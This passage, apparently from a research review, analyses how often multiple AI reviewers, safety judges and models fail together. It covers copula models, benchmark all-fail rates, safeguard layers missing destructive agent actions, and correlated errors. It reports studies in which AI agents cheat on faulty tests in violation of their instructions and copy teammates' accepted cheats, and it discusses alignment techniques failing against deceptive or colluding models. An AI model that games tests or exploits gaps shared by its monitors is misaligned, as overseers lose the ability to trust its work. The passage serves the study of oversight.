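The tetrachoric correlation can be much larger than φ, the Pearson correlation of the yes-or-no results. If the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the two AI reviewers that each miss 1 harmful action in 1,000 will both miss the same 54 harmful actions in a million, and φ will be only 0.053. An analyst who put 0.053 into the Gaussian copula instead of 0.5 would predict 1.8 joint misses in a million, a thirtyfold underestimate.

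Chen acknowledges that an earlier version of the same analysis mistakenly used φ in place of the tetrachoric correlation. With φ, the Gaussian model seemed to understate the all-fail rate of 67 language models on mathematics problems by a factor of 32. With the tetrachoric correlation, the factor was about 2.5.

### Results from 67 language models

Chen's study, from June 2026, covers models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small models that anyone can download. Its main test is MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with written answers that a program can grade. All 67 models completed 330 of the problems. The best model solved 83.6% of them, and there were 17 that no model solved, so the all-fail rate is 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

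Chen compared this rate with the predictions of several models fitted to pair data.

| Model fitted to pairs | Predicted all-fail rate | Observed rate divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one correlation for all pairs, wrongly using φ (0.53) | 0.16% | 32 |
| Gaussian, one tetrachoric correlation for all pairs (0.78) | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| Gaussian, a separate tetrachoric correlation for each pair | 2.3% | 2.25 |
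| Clayton, with λ = 0.69 | 2.6% | 1.96 |

Fitting each pair separately barely narrowed the gap, so treating all pairs alike does not explain it. The Clayton copula did not close the gap either, although it has tail dependence. Even the lower confidence limit of 3.0% is above all four predictions. The third row probably exaggerates the gap a little. No single normal distribution could have all 2,211 estimated correlations, so Chen replaced them with the nearest possible set, which lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74.

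The gap also grew with the number of models when Chen repeated the comparison on random groups of different sizes drawn from the 67. For pairs, observation and prediction agreed, as they must when the statistical model is fitted to pairs. The ratio then rose steadily to 2.5 for the full set. The groups share the same models and the same few problems, so the trend adds little independent evidence, but it shows why a check on small groups could miss the gap.

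Results on other tests varied with the subject and the form of the questions. The ratios below use the Gaussian model with one tetrachoric correlation.

| Test | Models | Questions all models failed | All-fail rate (95% interval) | Observed rate divided by prediction (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.5 (1.7–3.4) |
| MATH-Hard, more difficult problems | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 8.3 (4.5–16) |
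| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 3.1 (1.5–6.2) |
| GPQA-Diamond science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) | – |
| GPQA-Diamond science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | – |

Joint failure was slightly less common on the harder mathematics problems, despite the ratio of 8.3. The fitted correlation was also lower, at 0.69, which reduced the prediction. With the MATH-500 correlation of 0.78, the ratio would have been 3.3. On the programming problems, fitting each pair separately reduced the ratio from 3.1 to 1.7. There were only five joint failures on those problems, so the true gap could be anywhere from modest to large.

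All these failures are far more common than the reviewers' misses. Even the best model got 16% of the MATH-500 problems wrong. The results therefore show that pair data can mislead in practice, but they can't provide a correction factor for systems that fail once in 1,000 cases.

### Multiple choice and free response

The table's two science rows use questions from the same source. Chen removed the answer options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and asked 18 models to write their own answers. Five AI judges graded these by majority vote. Among the 11 models tested on both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Every model gave a usable answer to 79 of the questions, and all 18 were wrong on 10 of those.

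The size of the increase is uncertain. The all-fail rate was 24.1% when an answer needed all five judges' approval to count as correct, and 3.8% when it needed only one's. The multiple-choice result also came from 52 models, and a smaller group is more likely to fail together, so group size may explain part of the increase. But the questions that dropped out were harder than average, and including them would probably have raised the rate.

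Multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance because some models may guess correctly. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about 3 in 10 million. An all-fail rate near zero on such a test therefore doesn't show that at least one model knew each answer. Free-response tests are a better guide for AI systems that write code or plans, since those tasks have no options to choose from.

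Real models do not guess at random, however, so they can still all fail on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 models failed together on about 1.6% of the questions. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, and all six were wrong on the same 8.2% of four-option questions. The researchers used model results to select the questions, so that rate does not describe Bazi questions in general.

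### The common-shock model

Chen offers a simple model of what the pair statistics miss. With probability π, an input is so hard that every system fails on it. On all other inputs, each system fails independently with probability s. For m systems this gives

marginal failure rate: p = π + (1 − π)s

joint failure rate of any pair: r = π + (1 − π)s²

all-fail rate: π + (1 − π)sᵐ.

As the group grows, sᵐ approaches zero and the all-fail rate approaches π. Under a Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs, the all-fail rate keeps falling towards zero. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1 for two systems and eventually grows without limit as more systems are added.

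The difference can grow quickly, as in the example of the reviewers. Suppose each reviewer still misses 1 harmful action in 1,000, and any two both miss 54 in a million. In the common-shock model, π is then about 53 in a million. The next table gives the number of harmful actions per million that would get past every reviewer under each of the three models, which fit the pair data equally well.

| Number of reviewers | Common shock | Gaussian | Clayton |
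|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 53 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 53 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Going from two reviewers to ten would cut the misses more than 700-fold with a Gaussian copula, but would barely reduce them with a common shock.

We can describe all three models by how difficulty varies between inputs. Let D be the probability that each system fails on a particular input, and suppose that the systems fail independently given D. The marginal failure rate is the average of D over all inputs, the joint failure rate of a pair is the average of D², and the all-fail rate of m systems is the average of Dᵐ. Pair data determine only the first two averages. When m is large, Dᵐ is close to zero except on inputs where D is close to 1, so the all-fail rate depends almost entirely on how many inputs are nearly impossible for every system. The common-shock model assumes as many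 such inputs as the pair data allow.

### Is a common cause responsible?

Chen argues that the gap comes from a common cause that makes every model fail at once, and that smooth tail dependence of the Clayton kind can't produce it. The table for the reviewers supports this distinction, because the Clayton copula gives lower all-fail rates than the Gaussian even though its λ is about 0.025 and the Gaussian's is zero. So a positive λ does not guarantee that a large group will often fail together at ordinary failure rates.

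Chen's simulations support this. For 53 models with errors generated from a Clayton copula, the Gaussian prediction was too low by a factor of 4.0 when λ was 0.71, but only 2.6 when λ was 0.84. Stronger tail dependence also raises the pairwise correlation, so the Gaussian model captures more of it. When a common shock affected 5% of questions, the factor exceeded 10 million. These simulations appear to use φ without the tetrachoric correction, so the contrast between the Clayton and common-shock results is more informative than the exact factors.

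The evidence that a common shock explains the real data is weaker. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, but this doesn't show whether those problems are impossible or just very hard. If each model had an independent 99.9% chance of failing a certain problem, all 67 would fail it 94% of the time. The difference would matter for a much larger group, since a thousand such models would all fail only 37% of the time. Chen also tried only a few families of copulas. A more flexible copula could match the observed rate, although an analyst would need data on joint failures of larger groups to choose it.

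It is also unclear what the common cause would be. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models estimating unfamiliar quantities. Together, 30 such models provided about as much information as 1.65 models with independent errors. The paper lists three possible explanations: knowledge that the models learned from similar text, the way the questions were constructed, and errors in the answer key. Only the first is a shared weakness of the models, and better questions or grading could remove the other two.

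Grading errors could account for much of the gap on MATH-500. If nine of the 17 problems had wrong reference answers, eight true joint failures would remain, or 2.4%. That is close to the Gaussian prediction of 2.3%, though the prediction would also change somewhat. On the programming test, Chen guarded against grading errors by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader. A gap remained, but it is based on just five problems.

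### A Gaussian copula that appears to fit

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) view the Gaussian copula more favourably in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. The paper is about how to choose a small group of language models whose combined answers are as accurate as possible. They turned multiple-choice questions from a medical test and a general knowledge test into statements that 12 or 13 models had to call true or false. They then estimated a tetrachoric correlation for each pair of models, generated artificial errors from the fitted copula, and compared these with the real ones.

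The copula reproduced the joint failure rates of pairs, which the fitting method guarantees. Turkmen and colleagues also counted how many models failed on the same question, which checks the copula beyond pairs. They report that the real and artificial counts matched closely on both tests, and they conclude that the Gaussian copula is an appropriate model.

Several differences could explain why Chen found a gap and they did not. Their groups were much smaller, and Chen's gap grew with group size. True-or-false questions are also easier to guess correctly than multiple-choice ones. Finally, they compared bar charts by eye, and the tallest bar was the one for no failures. A twofold error in the small bar for failure by all 12 models would be easy to miss, even though it would be about as large as the gap on MATH-500.

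Turkmen and colleagues' own data also contain signs of a common cause. In a third test, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.90. Turkmen and colleagues attribute part of this correlation to sarcastic or ambiguous reviews that all the models tend to misread. They also write that the models almost never made errors simultaneously in this test, which is hard to reconcile with such a high correlation.

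The Gaussian copula may still serve their purpose, because a majority vote depends less on the extreme tail. They prove that if every pair has the same tetrachoric correlation ρ and each model is wrong at the same rate ε, below one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. On the medical test, the average error rate was 25.4% and the average correlation was 0.55, which gives a limit of about 19%. The real models differed in accuracy, so the formula applies only roughly, but combining all 12 produced an error rate of 18.8%. The best group of five reached 16.3%.

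This limit on voting does not apply to the all-fail rate. In the same Gaussian model, a vote of infinitely many models would still be wrong 19% of the time, but for every question at least one model would be right. A company might do well using the copula to choose five models for a vote, but if it used the same copula to estimate how often a harmful action gets past all its reviewers, the estimate could be far too low.

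Credit markets ran into a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks widely used a Gaussian copula, which David X. Li had applied to loan defaults in 2000, to price securities backed by pools of debt. Some of these securities lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together. To match their prices, analysts had to assume a higher correlation than they did for securities exposed to the first few defaults. Chen finds the same pattern in language models. On MATH-500, the Gaussian model reproduces the observed all-fail rate only if its correlation is raised from the measured 0.78 to 0.89.

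## What has been measured about AI systems failing together?

Almost all measurements of AI systems failing together are of ordinary errors, such as wrong answers to exam questions, because these are common enough to count. Models from different companies share many of these errors, and more capable models tend to share more of them. The measurements do not give q for failures as rare as those of reviewers A and B, which each miss 1 harmful action in 1,000.

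### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 language models. It uses the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options and random choice would give 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link between the models.

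This agreement rate differs from q, the chance that the second model is wrong at all. The agreement rate matters to a company that compares two models' answers and investigates whenever they differ. On Helm, only 40% of joint errors would trigger an investigation, compared with 67% if the models picked wrong options at random. The rate is uninformative for reviewers that can only allow or stop an action, because two such reviewers that are both wrong always give the same verdict.

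Kim and colleagues also estimated how much different features of a pair of models add to the rate at which they agree when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 13.5 points higher than two average models. Buying from two suppliers would therefore remove only a small part of the agreement.

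Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the effect of accuracy. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. As models improve, these questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to study separate deployments. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But the 20% is not a joint failure rate, because every firm should rank a poorly qualified applicant low.

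Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. They start from an existing measure called error consistency. Let c be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share expected if their errors were independent. Error consistency is

k = (c − e) / (1 − e).

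When the two models have the same failure rate, k equals the error correlation φ. To create Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), Goel and colleagues replace c with the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. They replace e with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for independent models and at most 1. It combines how often two models fail together with how often they give the same wrong answer, so one cannot recover q from it.

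Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. These were also ordinary errors. Greater similarity does not necessarily mean more joint failures. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time with φ = 0.3, and their successors are each wrong 20% of the time with φ = 0.5. The joint failure rate falls from 23% to 12%, but it goes from 1.45 times to 3 times what it would be if the models failed independently. A company therefore gains less from using a second model than it would expect from the models' accuracy.

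Similarity also affects how one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without access to the solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

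### Forecasts and simulated markets

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already settled. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

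This correlation overstates what the models have in common, because the same outcome enters both errors. If half of the events happen and two forecasters independently pick 30% or 70% at random for each event, the correlation between their errors is still 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures use the same definition of error. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. However, these are ordinary errors rather than severe failures, and the models are now old.

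Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examine language models that trade in the same financial market. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and split each model's trades into a part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder that reflected everything else, such as recent price trends. More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so the evidence for the trend with capability is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

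If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. For these models, the second term was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of traders could only roughly halve the variance. But the remainders are not necessarily mistakes, since responding to a price trend can be sensible.

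Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. This benefit disappeared when all the AI traders received the same commentary falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary misled all three models tested, each in a separate market. Pricing errors this large are closer to an extreme joint failure than wrong exam answers are, but the experiment can't show how often a common cause would occur, because it supplied one in every round.

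### Rules and AI judges

Yang's October 2026 study is the closest to the two-reviewer example. It tests safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may take an action, such as running a command that could destroy data or expose a password. The failures are of a serious kind but frequent, with typical miss rates of about 10%.

The test set contains 1,119 written actions from three collections, including 560 that a safeguard should block. The safeguards are a rule layer, which searches an action's text for 174 patterns, and four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. They both missed 29 of the same actions, which is the 5.2% mentioned earlier, while 1.1% would be expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed 13.4%, and it and Opus both missed seven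 of the same actions, or 1.3%, compared with an expected 1.4%. Given a miss by Opus, q was 0.49 for Haiku and 0.12 for the rule layer.

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(P) / ln(g).

If P is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, then ln(P)/ln(g) is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would together miss a share P. For Haiku and Opus, this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and Opus, it is 2.06.

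When all of one layer's misses fall within another's, n equals 1 only if the two layers have the same miss rate. Otherwise the minimum n is ln(m)/ln(g), where m is the lowest miss rate in the group. A very weak layer can therefore appear independent. Yang tried a second rule engine that missed 86% of the actions. Its pairs with the judges had n values of 1.91 to 1.97, but the minimum for those pairs was 1.83 to 1.88.

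Judges could also refer an action to a human. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The table shows the results under both rules.

| Safeguards | Joint misses, referrals count as catches | Equivalent layers | Joint misses, referrals count as misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
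| Three Claude judges | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Adding a third Claude judge to the first two stopped only three more actions. If no human is available to handle referrals, the rule layer and one judge let fewer actions through than all four judges together.

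A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud computing, which reduced its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. The extra rules stopped none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the same actions as the extra rules.

Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges but did not establish independence. Yang's test for independence required the 90% interval for the odds ratio between their misses to lie between 0.5 and 2. Three of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge could not have passed with only 560 actions, even if their odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth failed because its interval, 0.36 to 1.35, extended below 0.5. Yang also set a looser requirement, that φ be below 0.30. All four pairs met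 it, but so did a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, which showed it was too weak to be useful.

The near-independence may also not hold for other collections of actions. The rule layer's developers had tuned it on one of the three collections. When Yang ran the safeguards on 558 risky shell commands from another research team, every safeguard missed most of them. On these commands, the misses of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

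All five safeguards missed the same two of the 560 actions. This gives an all-fail rate of 0.36%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 1.3%.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much joint failure results when some inputs are harder than others. They imagine a large population of programmers who each write a version of the same program. The share of versions that fail on an input is its difficulty, D. As before, the marginal failure rate p is the average of D, and the joint failure rate r of two randomly chosen versions is the average of D², so

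r − p² = variance of D.

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if D is the same for practically every input. Separately written versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise they fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

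The conditional failure rate is r/p, so

q = p + (variance of D)/p.

When p is small, even slight variation in difficulty can make q many times larger than p. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and only one version in ten fails on the hardest inputs. The average failure rate is about 1 in 5,000. Their figures imply a q of 0.03, about 145 times what it would be if versions failed independently. They calculate that a majority vote among five such versions would fail about 100 times less often than a single version. If failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. To fail less than once in a billion runs, the vote would need 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

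Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty for every input. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two marginal rates plus the covariance between the two difficulties. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. The model could explain Yang's results, since different actions may well be hard for a pattern-matching rule and a language model, though many of the shell commands were hard for both.

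The 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program shows the effect of difficulty at low failure rates. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the versions separately. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each version first had to pass its own set of 200 tests. On 1,255 of a million inputs, at least two versions failed. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

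Knight and Leveson's counts also give q at an average failure rate slightly below that of the two AI reviewers. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, 26 times the average failure rate. These failures were rare but not necessarily serious, because an error in any of 241 results counted as a failure.

Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. One program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of those. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs, and no Virginia program failed on any of them. The average q for a population of systems can therefore be far from the q for the two that a company uses.

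The programmers' mistakes show how difficulty produces such coincidences. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Several also overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to flaws in the instructions. About half of the faults they found involved more than one program.

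Testing can make systems more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also reduce the diversity between versions. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of acceptance tests because a common set could filter out the same faults from all of them.

### Shared training, suppliers and instructions

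Eckhardt and Lee's model does not explain why an input is hard. D is a failure rate within one population of systems, and language models form a population trained on much the same text. They may all fail on an input because any system would, or because that text contains an error or gap. A system with different training would help only in the second case.

Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' joint failure comes from difficulty. Yang rated an action as hard if many of the other safeguards missed it, then checked whether two judges still failed together more often than expected among actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which safeguards are used for the rating and how referrals are counted. When the rating uses only the other judges, a blind spot shared by all the judges also counts as difficulty, so the 62%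 may include effects of shared training. The remaining joint misses don't necessarily have a separate common cause, because a better measure of difficulty might explain more of them. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason why more capable models make more similar errors.

Using AI systems from different providers appears to give little protection against joint failures. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested it on two of the three collections. Together, that judge and GPT-5.5 provided only 1.26 equivalent layers when referrals counted as misses, no better than two judges from the same company. Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues also found that sharing a provider had small or insignificant effects.

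These comparisons cover wrong answers, not service failures. Researchers usually discard or repeat a test when a model fails to respond. In Yang's test on shell commands, a filter on the provider's platform blocked all of one judge's responses in four batches, and the main analysis leaves out those 40 commands. In real use, a missing verdict could be a failure, and two reviewers that depend on the same platform could lose their verdicts at the same time.

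Shared instructions can also act as a common cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass this test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Among agents that saw nobody else's work, 4 of 68 cheated under the basic instructions. When the instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A company that gave all its agents these expanded instructions would raise every agent's failure rate at once, even without contact between them.

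### Spread from one agent to another

In the difficulty model, one system's failure has no influence on another. This assumption fails when agents can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In some of them, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

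To isolate the cause, Vaid also varied the record while keeping the model, problem and rules the same. For GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. Labelling the cheat as rejected only partly reduced cheating. When an AI reviewer had examined the cheats and rejected nearly all of them, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

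In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, all the agents followed the rule.

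These are ordinary failures on small programming tasks, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results still matter because the other studies could not detect failures that spread from one system to another. Chen's study of 67 models, Yang's study and those based on leaderboards all recorded each system's answers separately. If reviewer B can see that reviewer A has approved an action, q could be much higher than in a test where B decides alone.

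Errors could also spread from AI systems to people. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but movement towards the correct answer accounted for the shift. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

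### Alignment techniques with common weaknesses

No experiment has measured how often different alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as people intend) would fail together in a catastrophe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) approach the question by argument. They consider seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judge whether each condition would undermine each technique.

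Three inexpensive training techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. The first trains a model on human ratings of its answers, the second uses ratings from an AI system, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly, or if a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. All three also depend on answers being easier to check than to produce. The second and third, which use AI feedback, are also exposed to collusion between AI systems.

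Other combinations look more promising, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which Dung and Mai expect to help expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering identifies and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It may fail against a model that learned early on to deceive, but Dung and Mai consider it resistant to most of the conditions that threaten debate. The only condition they think would clearly undermine both is a model generalising dangerously from its safety training.

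Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are unsettled. For example, their table lists iterated amplification, in which a human splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Counting shared weaknesses also does not give q, because the conditions have not been assigned probabilities. Training on human ratings and training on AI ratings share five weaknesses, while debate and representation engineering share one. But if dangerous generalisation were far more likely than the other conditions, both pairs could fail together almost equally often.

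## Can near-failures be extrapolated to joint extreme failures?

A test with no joint failures may still contain many near-failures. When a record lacks the most extreme events, statisticians usually extrapolate from the high values it does contain. Hydrologists use this approach to estimate the height of a 1,000-year flood from a few decades of water levels. The approach is based on extreme value theory, which researchers have applied to single AI systems with some success. The theory also has a version for two systems, but no published study appears to have used it on AI models.

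### Forecasts for one system

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast a language model's worst behaviour over far more queries. A model's answers vary at random, so a query that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a harmful one on another. The probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour is called its elicitation probability, p. This probability can serve as a risk score because it separates dangerous queries from safe ones even if no query in the test produces harm.

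The method has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of all possible queries that would score higher. For the i-th highest score, the estimate is i/(m + 1).
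4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a as the forecast of the highest score among n queries.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line, since log S is nearly linear in the upper tail of many distributions. Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on the fitted line it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

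Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

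The line outperformed the bell curve by more when forecasting how many queries would exceed a set elicitation probability. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, while the bell curve's was between 3.3 and 4.0. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether changes to a model's standing instructions would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The line's average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

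These experiments extend the line by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating them. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which could make the forecasts too low.

### Sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of this forecast into three main parts:

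- *Sampling noise.* A tester treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but by chance it may really be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 event. With ten points, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, even if the true tail is perfectly straight.
- *Curvature.* If the true tail bends, a straight line misses it. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line and too high if they level off.
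- *Missing kinds of input.* If a rare kind of input is absent from the test but present in real use, the line describes only the other inputs. The forecast may then be far too low.

All three parts can be large on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

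A fixed safety margin would not correct these errors, because their direction varies. For a similar offensive-word score on a broader set of flagged prompts, forecasts were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts but too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts based on reply length or general toxicity were also mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these scores approach an upper limit, so the true tail flattens while the line keeps rising.

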